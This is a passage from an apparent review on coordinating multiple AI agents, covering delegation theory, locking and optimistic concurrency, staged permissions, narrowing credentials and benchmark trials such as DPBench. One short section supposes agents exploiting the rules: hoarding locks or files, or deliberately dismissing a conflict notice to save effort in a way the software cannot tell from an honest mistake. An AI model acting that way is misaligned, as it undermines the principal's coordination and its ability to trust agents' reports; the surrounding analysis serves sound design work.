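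The principal can hold a separate auction for each task if winning one doesn't affect an agent's preferences about the next. If it does, an agent may take a loss on the first task to gain an advantage on the second. Dobakhshari and colleagues correct for this with an auction that accounts for the effect of each win on the next task, again with linear costs.

### Limits that depend on the other agent's report

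The principal may be unable to pay, for example if the agents belong to departments of one firm and have no budgets of their own. It can still vary how much freedom each agent has.

*Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) studies a principal that needs one action from each of two agents. For example, each agent might decide how strictly its own software module checks incoming data, from 0 (accept everything) to 1 (reject anything unusual). Each agent knows the best setting for its module and cares only about matching it. The principal's *adaptation payoff* rises as each setting suits its module better, and its *coordination payoff* rises as the two settings get closer to each other.

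In contingent delegation, each agent reports its best setting, and the principal then lets it choose from a range of settings that depends on the other agent's report. An agent's own report affects only the other agent's range, so the agent gains nothing by lying. Gan and colleagues show that any deterministic rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is equivalent to contingent delegation.

They find the best ranges in two steps. For example, suppose each agent's best setting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The principal loses the squared distance between each setting and its best value, plus half the squared distance between the two settings.

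1. Find agent 1's range as if agent 2 were free to use its own best setting, s₂. The range runs from s₂/2 to (1 + s₂)/2. Do the same for agent 2.
2. Allow for the fact that agent 2 isn't free either. The limits stop moving where one agent's upper limit meets the other's lower limit. Here, no agent's lower limit ever rises above 1/3, and no agent's upper limit ever falls below 2/3.

If the best settings are 0.9 and 0.1, the first step alone would hold agent 1 down to 0.55, assuming that agent 2 will choose 0.1. But agent 2 must move up, so agent 1 doesn't need to move down as far. With both steps, the agents choose 2/3 and 1/3. A principal that knew both best settings would choose 0.7 and 0.3, which is only slightly better.

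If coordination becomes more important to the principal, both agents get narrower ranges. If one agent's work becomes more important, that agent gets more freedom and the other gets less, which is a partial form of priority.

Contingent delegation depends on neither agent caring what the other does. With the shared resource, agent 1 would report whatever narrowed agent 2's range most, so the scheme would not get truthful reports. It suits agents whose actions jointly affect the principal but don't affect each other.

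### Menus that reveal ability

A principal can also learn about an agent's ability from the kind of freedom the agent chooses. *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013) studies a case where the best decision is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows at first. The agent will later receive a signal that is correct with probability p and pure noise otherwise. Only the agent knows p. The agent also prefers somewhat higher decisions than the principal does.

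If the principal knew p, it would give a more capable agent a wider range of decisions, because such an agent more often has good reason to make an extreme one. When only the agent knows p, a less capable agent would claim to be more capable to get the wider range. The principal can prevent this by letting the agent choose between two options, one that allows only extreme decisions and one that allows only moderate ones. The table shows, for a made-up example, the average squared distance between the decision the agent would prefer after its signal and the nearest allowed decision.

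| | Below 0.3 or above 0.7 | From 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal always correct | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Signal correct 20% of the time | 0.023 | 0 |

The more capable agent chooses the extremes. The less capable agent knows its signal will never move its estimate outside 0.4 to 0.6, so it chooses the moderate option. Neither has a reason to imitate the other, even without payments.

The menu prevents the abler agent from making a moderate decision when one would be best. Kováč and Krähmer find that, when the best decision is uniformly distributed, the menu is still worth using if the difference in ability is large compared with the agent's bias. If the difference is small, the principal should offer everyone the same range. For intermediate differences, a single range is better if the agent is sufficiently likely to be the abler type.

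The model has only one agent. A principal could offer the menu to several agents and rank them by their choices, but an agent that foresaw this would choose with its rank in mind. The menu is therefore more reliable for deciding how much freedom each agent gets than for deciding who goes first.

### Letting agents propose and the principal choose

In *delegated search*, several agents look for solutions in parallel, each proposes one, and the principal picks a winner without ranking the agents. The winning agent gets whatever its solution is worth to that agent, and the others get nothing. The principal can check how much it would benefit from a proposal, for example by running tests, but it never sees the solutions that agents hold back.

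Competition between agents can help the principal. Suppose agent 1 has found two solutions, one worth 10 to the principal and 1 to the agent, the other worth 7 to the principal and 5 to the agent. If agent 2's best solution is worth 6 to the principal, agent 1 can propose its second solution and still be chosen. If agent 2 could offer 9, agent 1 would have to propose its first. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) proves that when agents know one another's solutions, the principal always gets at least the value of the runner-up's best solution.

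With similar agents, the runner-up's best solution is usually close to the best overall. If three agents each find ten solutions with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best overall is worth about 0.97 on average, and the runner-up's best about 0.92. The principal doesn't need to know what the agents are likely to find.

The result changes when agents are unequal. If one agent holds every solution useful to the principal, the others put no pressure on it, and it can propose whatever suits it best. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that a principal with no prior knowledge can then lose almost all the value of the search. If the principal knows how likely each agent is to find solutions of each value, it can announce a minimum standard and secure at least half of the best possible value on average (a price of anarchy of 2). No rule can guarantee more than half in every case. The guarantee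 is the same with a single agent, so adding weak agents to a strong one may gain nothing.

Agents must also know enough about their rivals for competition to influence their proposals. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases where it is an equilibrium for even equal agents to propose the solutions worst for the principal when they know only which solutions their rivals are likely to hold. Their positive result for this setting is weak because, even in large teams with independent preferences and evenly spread values, the principal can get its best solution only if agents are willing to forgo up to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

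*Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee for equal agents. With k of them, a principal that sets the right minimum standard gets at least 1 − O((ln k)/k) of the best possible value, and no rule can bring the shortfall below the order of 1/k. The guarantee doesn't depend on competition, so it holds even if every agent tries to make the winning solution as bad for the principal as it can while keeping some chance of winning.

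Suppose the value of each agent's best solution is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With ten agents and a minimum of 0.79, there is a 91% chance that at least one agent can meet the minimum. Even if the winner only just meets it, the principal gets about 0.72 on average, or 79% of the best possible average. With 100 agents and a minimum of 0.95, the principal gets about 95% of the best possible average. The share rises because more agents might hold an acceptable solution. Bechtel and Dughmi's guarantee also falls to one half when agents are unequal, because one agent may hold everything of value.

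### Delegated search with language models

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, apply delegated search to language models solving mathematics problems. Their method has five steps:

1. Three agent models each generate a set of candidate answers by searching through different lines of reasoning.
2. Each agent submits one answer, drawn at random according to a set of probabilities.
3. Another model, acting as principal, ranks the three submissions.
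4. An agent's score is its rank, from +1 for the top to −1 for the bottom, multiplied by how often the agent produced that answer among its own samples.
5. A program raises the probability of answers that have scored well, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and GSM-Hard contains the same kind of word problems with larger numbers. rStar, an earlier method, uses a second model to filter lines of reasoning.

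| Problems | One answer, with worked examples in the prompt | Majority of 16 answers | rStar | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.0 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K | 40.4 | 62.8 | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 17.7 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 |

ALIGN beat the best alternative on all three sets, but by only 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points. The GSM8K test set has about 1,300 problems, so a difference of 1.5 points could be due to chance. When all three agents were copies of one model that differed only in how much randomness they used, ALIGN scored 34.4% on MATH and rStar 33.0%, which suggests the method doesn't need different models.

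Individual agents' scores changed little. The Mistral-based agent went from 30.4% to 32.6% on MATH, and the Zephyr-based agent went from 60.2% to 60.1% on GSM8K. In a smaller test with 300 questions from each set and a different principal, ALIGN again did best, but the weakest agent's score on MATH fell from 18.7% to 16.1%. Zhu and colleagues name Qwen2.5-7B as the principal for the main runs in one place and Llama-2-7B in another.

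The theory behind ALIGN assumes equal agents whose preferences aren't opposed to the principal's. Under these assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove that several agents do at least as well as one agent with the same total number of candidates. In support of the assumption about preferences, the agents' scores were positively correlated with the principal's on 66% to 93% of problems, depending on the agent and the problem set.

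The experiment provides little evidence about whether language models respond to incentives, because the models generated their answers before the competition began, and the program, not the models, adjusted the probabilities in response to the scores. The agents were also small models with modest accuracy, so the gains may not carry over to stronger ones.

### Spending a limited number of checks

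A principal that can test an agent's ability doesn't need to infer it from the agent's choices. But tests take time and money, so the principal may not be able to test every agent. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) considers agents that arrive one after another and each want one of a fixed number of places. The principal must accept or reject each agent on arrival and has fewer tests than places. A tested agent gets a place only if its claim was true.

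Suppose three agents apply for two places, their quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the principal has one test. It can treat the first agent in two ways:

- **Accept it untested.** This brings in 0.5 on average and saves the test. The principal then tests the second agent if it claims a quality above 0.5, and otherwise gives the last place to the third. This adds 0.625, for a total of 1.125.
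- **Test it if it claims more than 0.5.** Half the time it passes, with an average quality of 0.75, and the next agent gets the other place untested, for a total of 1.25. The other half of the time, the two remaining agents get the places, for a total of 1. The average is again 1.125.

Taori proves that this tie holds whenever more places than tests remain. Accepting an agent untested is then as good as setting the right threshold and testing the agent if its claim exceeds it, because testing improves selection now but worsens it later by the same amount. Once the remaining tests equal the remaining places, the principal should always use the threshold. In the example, testing the second agent for the last place yields 0.625, compared with 0.5 for accepting it untested.

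These results assume perfect tests and a principal whose payoff is the sum of the chosen agents' qualities. They don't cover cases like the joint project, where one agent's contribution depends on the other's.

### Asking agents about one another

Agents that have worked together may know one another's abilities better than any test could show, but they will report this knowledge only if they have a reason to. In *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, Makihara (2026) identifies positive externalities as one such reason. In the model, the principal wants to give one good, such as the lead role on a project, to the ablest agent. If agent j gets it, j receives a payoff equal to its ability vⱼ, and every other agent i receives a fraction αᵢ of vⱼ. Each agent knows its own ability and that of its neighbours in a network. The principal knows the network and the fractions, but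 not the abilities.

The externality alone isn't enough to ensure that a weaker agent lets a stronger one lead. Suppose two agents have abilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and α is 1/2 for both. The weaker agent gains 0.6 from leading and only 0.45 from letting the other lead, so it would rather claim the role.

The principal can fix this by withholding some or all of the leadership role when the two agents disagree. Each agent names a leader. If both name the same agent, that agent gets the whole role. If each names itself, each gets a third of the role and the principal withholds the remaining third. If each names the other, neither gets any of it.

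- The abler agent names itself whatever the other does. If the weaker agent also claims the role, the abler one gets (0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.4 by contesting it and 0.3 by conceding.
- The weaker agent can foresee this. It gets (0.6 + 0.45)/3 = 0.35 by contesting and 0.45 by conceding, so it concedes.

The more capable agent therefore leads, and the principal never has to withhold anything. When α is 1/2, the same shares work for any two agents of unequal ability, so the principal can set the shares without knowing the agents' abilities.

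For larger groups, Makihara proves that a rule can guarantee the right choice, whatever the agents believe about one another, if and only if at least two agents know everyone's ability. The principal can then compare their reports. One such agent is enough if no agent completely rules out any possible abilities or behaviour of the others. If no agent knows everyone's ability, the principal can look for the largest group in which two members know the abilities of all the rest, and choose the most able agent in that group. Only agents outside the group could then be more able than the chosen one.

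For a team of coding agents, the principal could create this knowledge by having two agents review everyone's work. The method still works only if agents benefit when a more capable colleague gets the role. If giving a more capable agent priority harms the others, as in the shared resource case, they have no reason to name that agent.

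## How software enforces an order among AI agents

After choosing an order, a principal still has to make the agents follow it. Yang, Li and colleagues argue that prompts telling agents to be careful with shared files give limited and brittle guarantees. Enforcing the order in the software that carries out the agents' actions is more reliable. Most of the methods for doing this come from databases, where many programs have long shared the same records.

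### Lost updates and stale reads

Suppose two agents open the same file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and each saves its own version of the whole file. The second save erases the first agent's change, which is called a *lost update*, and neither agent sees an error. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, produced lost updates in Letta, a program that lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents read a shared plan and added a step to it at the same time, and 18 of the 24 additions were lost.

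Agents can also do damage without overwriting anything. In an example from *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agent A reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Meanwhile, agent B renames that function. Both complete their tasks, but A's code calls a function that no longer exists, because A relied on a *stale read*. Database programs face the same hazard for milliseconds at a time, but an agent may think for minutes between reading and writing, so much more can change.

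### Serialisability

A run is *serialisable* if the agents could have produced the same result by working one at a time, in some order. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that fails this test. A bad update has left several services on a live computer cluster running the wrong version of their software. Agent A has to find and repair them, while agent B has to set up a trial copy of one. A lists the services before the copy exists, and B reads the version number before A corrects it, so the copy ends up with the bad version. If A had finished first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had finished first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too. Giving each agent its own files would not have helped, because neither wrote to anything the other wrote to.

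Serialisability connects parallel and sequential authorisation, because the agents work at the same time but the principal gets a result that taking turns could have produced. In the shared resource example, suppose each agent checks how much is in use and then takes the amount that is best for itself. If they take turns, they use 6 and 3 units and earn 27 together, as before. If both check before either takes any, both take 6 and the yield is zero. Serialisability rules out the zero yield but allows either agent to go first, so a principal that cares which one does must also fix the order.

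### Locks

A lock reserves a file or record for an agent. Several agents can hold a shared lock to read the same file, but only one can hold an exclusive lock to write to it. Under *two-phase locking*, each agent keeps all its locks until it finishes its task, which guarantees a serialisable result.

Locking each action separately makes other agents wait less than locking the whole workflow, but it prevents few conflicts because the agent releases the lock while it decides what to do next. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents making incompatible changes to the same retail orders. Each run averaged 4.97 violations with no protection, 4.91 with a lock on each call, and none with a lock on the whole workflow. The workflow lock also delayed agents working on unrelated orders.

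When a task takes minutes or hours, every other agent that needs the file waits that long. Deadlock also becomes common, because agents read widely before they write. In the cluster example, both agents took shared locks on much of the cluster, and then each needed to write something that the other was still reading. The software broke the deadlock by cancelling B, which had to start again. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

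Smaller locks allow more parallel work. Two agents can edit different functions in one file if each locks only its own function, but they have to know in advance which parts they will need. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) compared broad and narrow claims on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, running each pair three times with each type of claim. A planning model declared which parts of the code each agent would or might change. With broad claims, the software reserved everything in the declaration. With narrow claims, it reserved only the definite changes, let an agent add the possible ones later, and blocked any other edit.

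| Rule | Both features worked | Runs in which the agents took turns | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claims, in parallel | 23% | 0% | 134 s |
| Broad claims | 50% | 97% | 188 s |
| Narrow claims | 22% | 40% | 172 s |
| Always one after the other | 50% | 100% | 181 s |

Broad claims were as reliable as taking turns because they nearly always made the agents take turns, including in 42 of the 45 runs on pairs that didn't conflict. Narrow claims stopped 46 of the 90 runs, and in 45 of those the agent was editing a file it had declared, but in a different place from the one it had declared. The percentages are rough because the pairs came from only seven underlying tasks. The pattern still suggests that locks on code will often amount to sequential authorisation with an added planning step.

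### Checking afterwards and retrying

*Optimistic* methods let every agent start at once:

1. The software records everything an agent reads and keeps its changes private.
2. When the agent finishes, the software checks whether anyone has since changed what it read.
3. If nobody has, the changes take effect. Otherwise the software discards them and the agent starts again.

Optimistic checking is ideal when agents rarely touch the same things. When they do, it saves no time over a lock, and the agents have to discard and redo work. Suppose ten agents with ten-minute tasks all need to change the same file. With a lock, they finish in 100 minutes and do 10 runs in total. With optimistic checking, one agent succeeds in each round and the others start over, so they also need 100 minutes but do 55 runs.

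Estimates of the extra token use differ. Lyu and colleagues chose tasks on which the agents would conflict, and found 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the token use of running the agents one at a time. Khan found much smaller increases in sessions that averaged at most about half a restart. Optimistic checking added about 8% to token use on one kind of task, while locks raised it by a factor of up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another. The two results are compatible because Khan's tools were simulated and his tasks led to fewer conflicts. A principal should probably measure how often its own agents conflict before choosing between the methods.

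The usual optimistic rule also favours whichever agent finishes first, which gives agents a reason to rush. It can't keep every change private, because some actions, such as restarting a live cluster or emailing a customer, take effect at once.

### Separate copies, merged at the end

Coding agents usually work on separate copies of the repository, which Git can create almost instantly. No agent has to wait for another, and conflicts appear when the software merges the copies. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system, CAID, that scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% with a shared one, while a single agent scored 57.2%. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that agents with separate copies of the code still share databases, network ports and outside services unless somebody separates those too.

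When agents work in parallel, their conflicting edits must be reconciled at the end. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* replayed 5,936 merges of agents' changes to overlapping files, and 21.1% had text conflicts. In a smaller sample of conflicts, always keeping the later agent's version would have reproduced the project's actual solution for 49.6% of the conflicting passages, and always keeping the earlier agent's version for 28.4%. No simple rule, including keeping both versions, worked for 23.8%. A fixed rule about whose edit stands is therefore a poor substitute for someone who understands both edits. Reconciling edits also takes time, and one developer interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026) reported that it took longer than doing the overlapping work in sequence would have.

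A merge without text conflicts can still be wrong. Suppose a project needs at least one of two backup jobs to stay on. Two agents each see that both are on, and each switches off a different one to save money. The changes are in different files and merge cleanly, but both backups are now off. This could not have happened if the second agent had seen the first one's change. Running tests after the merge would catch the problem only if somebody had written a test for it.

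### Letting the earlier agent prevail

The software can also settle conflicts by age or rank. Databases have used a rule called *wound-wait* since the 1970s. If an older task needs a lock that a younger one holds, the younger one gives it up and restarts. If a younger task needs a lock that an older one holds, it waits. This prevents deadlock because tasks wait only for older ones. A principal can use rank instead of age, much as prioritised planning does for robots. But a low-ranked agent can then lose an hour's work because a higher-ranked one asks for its file.

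Atomix, built by Mohammadi and colleagues, applies a less strict version of the rule to agents' tool calls. It numbers the tasks in order and records what each one reads and changes. It makes a task's results final only when no earlier task can still use the same resources. If an earlier task changes something that a later one has read, the later task must retry. In the retail test, this prevented every violation, and agents working on different orders never waited for each other.

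Atomix treats actions differently depending on whether it can undo them. It books a hotel at once and cancels the booking if the task fails, but holds back an email until the task is final. In 500 trials where a task failed after requesting an email, Atomix sent none of the emails, while a system that only tried to undo actions afterwards sent 400. Atomix relies on actions being labelled correctly, and 300 emails were sent when a developer had wrongly marked them as reversible. The order can also cause delays, because if an early agent hangs, later agents that need the same resource can't finish until the software stops waiting for it.

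### Letting the model judge the conflict

All these methods treat any overlap as a conflict, because ordinary software can't tell whether a change matters. A language model sometimes can. CoAgent, the system from Lyu and colleagues, uses this ability to avoid most waiting and restarting:

1. It fixes an order among the agents at launch but lets them all start immediately.
2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the version left by the agents before it in the order and hides changes by the agents after it.
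3. Changes take effect at once. If an earlier agent's change arrives late, CoAgent undoes the later agents' changes to the same object, applies the late one, and puts the others back on top. If a later agent has simply overwritten the object, the late change never needs to appear.
4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent's model decides whether the change affects its plan, and repairs only the parts that depended on the old value.
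5. An action that can't be undone, such as a payment, waits until every earlier agent has finished.

In the cluster example, B learned that A had corrected the version number. B then changed that field in its trial copy and kept everything else.

In CoAgent, notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. If they went both ways, two agents could correct each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8, agent 1 must set x to half of y, and agent 2 must set y to half of x. If each reacts to the other, the numbers keep halving. With one-way notices, agent 1 sets x to 4 and is done. Agent 2 may first set y to 4, but when notified of the new x, it sets y to 2 and stops, as if it had gone second. Only the later agent has to adjust its plan, and its value stands when both overwrite the same thing.

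Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, half from a simulated office and half from a live cluster. They took one task in each pair from an existing benchmark and wrote the other to interfere with it. They ran each method ten times on each pair, always with the same inexpensive model. The table gives the average speed over the ten pairs and the times for the cluster example.

| Method | Speed relative to one at a time | Cluster example | Correct in the cluster example |
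|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic checking | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Yes |

Without coordination, 13% of trials over the ten pairs ended correctly. CoAgent's success rate was about 5 percentage points lower than when the agents worked one at a time, and it used 15% more tokens. The shortfall came from five trials in which an agent received a notice and wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

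Lyu and colleagues prove that the final result is serialisable in the order fixed at launch, under three assumptions. Each agent must be able to do its task alone, every action must go through a tool that correctly declares what it reads and changes, and an agent that gets a notice must judge it correctly and repair the right parts. The five failures broke the last assumption, so the guarantee is weaker than a database's, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The tests also involved only two agents at a time. With a long line of agents, one early change could set off many repairs, and some agent would be more likely to misjudge a notice.

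### Permissions that depend on earlier steps

The methods described so far protect shared data, but a principal may also want to forbid a step until another has succeeded. *It's Not Just What Agents Can Do...It's When They Can Do It!* (Windley, 2026) treats this as a question of authorisation, since an action that is safe at one point in a task may be unsafe at another. For example, an agent that moves records between systems should be able to delete the originals only after somebody has verified the backup.

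Windley describes two ways to enforce an order among agents. The first is a standing policy that the software checks at every request, such as "permit deletion when the backup status is verified". This suits rules that apply to many tasks. The second is to issue permissions in stages. For example, an agent that installs a new version of a service at first has permission only for a small trial. When the trial passes its health checks, the monitoring system issues a new permission for the full release of that version. Either method can also require a person's approval, for instance before the agent pays an invoice. The agent must not be able to set the status or issue the permission itself.

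Such permissions can also help in the joint project, where agent 1 may shirk if it expects a conscientious agent 2 to work anyway. The principal can let agent 2 start only after agent 1's function has passed an independent test. If the test is reliable, though, the principal could simply pay agent 1 for passing it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that common web standards for delegated access can record who delegated to whom, but on their own they don't change the recipient's permission based on what it has already done.

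### Credentials that narrow at each handoff

An agent that passes on part of its task also has to pass on some authority. If it hands over its own credentials, the recipient can do everything the first agent could, including act out of turn. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes *scope attenuation*, which means narrowing the permissions at every handoff in a way that others can verify. For example, a coordinating agent with access to a whole repository for two hours might let a second agent edit one file for 30 minutes, and that agent might let a third read the file and run its tests.

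*CAPMAS* (2026) enforces an order among agents with Macaroons, digital tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. A Macaroon contains a list of restrictions and a signature. To narrow it, the holder adds a restriction and computes a new signature from the old one. The holder then passes on the Macaroon with only the new signature, from which the recipient can't recover the old one. The recipient can therefore add restrictions but not remove any. The issuer knows the original key, so it can recompute the signatures and detect tampering.

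In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs the narrower token it hands over. Before allowing an action, the software works back from the last token to the first and checks at each step that the signature is valid, that the permissions didn't grow, and that nobody has revoked the token. Revoking the coordinator's token therefore disables every token derived from it. *Overlaying Governance* adds other limits on delegation, such as a maximum number of handoffs or a requirement for approval by several parties.

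These designs are new, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing credentials at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a consensus. Narrow credentials also don't resolve conflicts between agents with equal rights. If two agents' tokens both allow edits to the sorting function, the principal still needs a lock, a check or a merge rule.

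### Scheduling from a graph of dependencies

Few tasks need all their steps done in a single order. A *dependency graph* lists the steps and draws an arrow from each step to those that need its result. The scheduler starts every step whose predecessors have finished, so independent steps run in parallel. Suppose two agents spend 5 minutes agreeing whether a lookup function returns a list or a dictionary. Writing the function and writing its caller then take 20 minutes each, and a joint test takes 10. The work takes 55 minutes one step at a time, but 35 with the graph, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

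*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) contrasts this with the usual agent loop, in which a model reads everything so far and picks one next step. Of the 70 open-source projects Wei surveyed, 42 worked this way. The loop has only one step ready at a time, and it relies on the model to remember to test code after changing it. Wei proposes keeping the graph unchanged while a plan is in force. After a failure, the software first retries the step, then repairs part of the plan, and only then asks for a new one. The paper reports no experiments on this design, but results from other systems suggest that a task graph helps. Yang and colleagues cite one system that solved 22% of its problems with a task graph and 10% without it.

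Khan shows that actions can take effect in the wrong order when software ignores the dependencies between them. LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, simultaneously starts all the actions a model requests in one turn. A model requested five steps in the right order, beginning with creating a database and ending with sending live traffic to it. With simulated delays, the fastest actions took effect first, so traffic could go to a database that didn't exist yet. The order was wrong in all 18 turns in which the model requested all five steps together, although the conversation record still showed the right order. Running the actions strictly in the requested order removed the problem.

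A scheduler can recover some of the lost time by guessing. *TomasuLLM* (2026) starts later tool calls before earlier ones have finished, but accepts their results only in the original order and only if the guess was right. This made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast.

The graph has to be correct, however. If an arrow is missing, two dependent steps can run at the same time, and an extra arrow makes an agent wait unnecessarily. Nikolaev's trial suggests that the hard part is predicting what an agent will need to touch.

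### What enforcement cannot do

Enforcing an order controls when each agent may act, but doesn't give it a reason to act well. Suppose the software enforces the order perfectly in the joint project, but each agent's bonus is only 1. Agent 2 gains at most 1/2 from working, which is too little to justify the effort, so it shirks whatever it sees. Agent 1 then has no reason to work either. The project fails three times in four, even though the result is serialisable and every credential is valid.

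Software can limit each agent to 3 units of the shared resource, however much the agent tries to take, but it can't block careless testing in the same way.

Agents with their own objectives can also exploit the rules. An agent that claims more files than it needs, or holds a lock longer than necessary, protects its own work but hinders the others. In CoAgent, a later agent that wants to save effort can dismiss a notice it should act on, and the software can't tell this from an honest mistake. The principal can charge for locks by the minute or test the finished work, but it has to design these incentives separately from the order.

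## What trials with AI agents show about order

Few trials with AI agents test whether the agents have a reason to work well. Most give every agent the same goal and measure how well the group performs, as the tests of CoAgent did. These trials therefore provide evidence about coordination but little about incentives.

### Taking turns at a shared table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about deadlock. Five agents sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five take their left fork at once and none puts it down, none of them can eat.

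In one version, all the agents chose at once, and the lowest-numbered agent got any contested fork. In the other, they took turns, and each saw the table as the previous agent had left it. The agents in a group were copies of one model and could not exchange messages. A control group chose its actions at random.

| Model | Deadlock, all at once | Deadlock, in turns | Meals per step, all at once | Meals per step, in turns |
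|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% | 0.303 | 0.048 |

Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models. Each percentage comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so GPT-5.2's 25% can't be distinguished from the random group's 13%. Random agents probably did well because they rarely all make the same move, whereas copies of one model that reason alike often do.

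Claude did no better when the agents took turns. In its deadlocked runs, about 36% of its moves were waits, and time ran out with agents holding one fork each and not putting it down.

The agents may have eaten fewer meals when taking turns because only one of them acted in each step. The paper describes a step in this version both as one agent's action and as a round in which all five agents act. The first description fits the results better, because even the random group ate only about a sixth as often. If it is correct, taking turns made the group slower, but four of the five models ate more per action. GPT-5.2, for example, ate 0.115 meals per action in turns and 0.446/5, or about 0.089, when all five acted at once.

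Avoiding deadlock also doesn't ensure that everyone eats. Gemini's groups never deadlocked when the agents acted in turns, but each group of five averaged only 1.7 meals in total over 30 steps.

### Stating an order in the prompt

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the instructions and the number of messages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. The agents still acted at the same time.

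| What the agents had | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| The rules but no goal | 100% | 0 |
| The standard prompt | 90% | 0.146 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.275 |
| A fixed order: even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents the left | 0% | 0.733 |
| The standard prompt and one round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.141 |
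| The standard prompt and three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.557 |

The fixed order works because a deadlock requires every agent to hold the fork on the same side. Under the rule, at least two neighbours reach first for the same fork. The one that doesn't get it waits without a fork, so it can't block the agent on its other side.

This rule also produced the most meals and needed no messages, but it divided the meals less evenly. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages. The rule for contested forks always favoured the lower-numbered agent, which probably contributed to the uneven division.

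One round of messages hardly helped, probably because each agent announced its plan before it knew the others' plans. With three rounds, agents could revise their plans, and they did what they had announced about 76% of the time. Showing agents the last few steps of the game made no detectable difference.

Every prompt with a goal told the agents to maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. The trial therefore shows that a model can follow a stated order when it has no reason to break it. It doesn't test whether an agent with the goal of getting more meals for itself would keep to the rule. Only one of the five models was tried with the prompts, and all five date from 2025.

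### Dividing a fixed budget

Whether several agents should work at once depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each team about the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had a smaller budget.

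Independent agents worked in parallel without seeing one another's work, and a program combined their answers. Debating agents exchanged arguments over several rounds. In an orchestrated team, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results. A hybrid team also had a lead agent, but its workers could message one another. Independent work is a clear case of parallel authorisation, while orchestration gives one agent a higher rank. No team worked in a fixed sequence.

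The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change with each of the first three kinds of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Debating | Orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −6% | −19% |
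| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read the news about a merger while a second reads official filings and a third studies the effect on operations. Crafting tasks are harder to divide well because each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents, although the first two jobs took almost no work, and then used its budget on messages. Averaged over all the tasks and teams, using several agents changed performance by −0.3%.

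Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. One of their tests accounts for having only six sets of tasks. In that test, success is still significantly higher where a single agent already does well, but this would be true even if adding agents always helped. The term that measures whether extra agents help less on such tasks is not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

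On software repair and command-line tasks, the 45% rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether a team would beat a single agent. But each score came from only 20 tasks, and the best of four noisy team scores will often exceed a low single-agent score by chance.

### How errors spread

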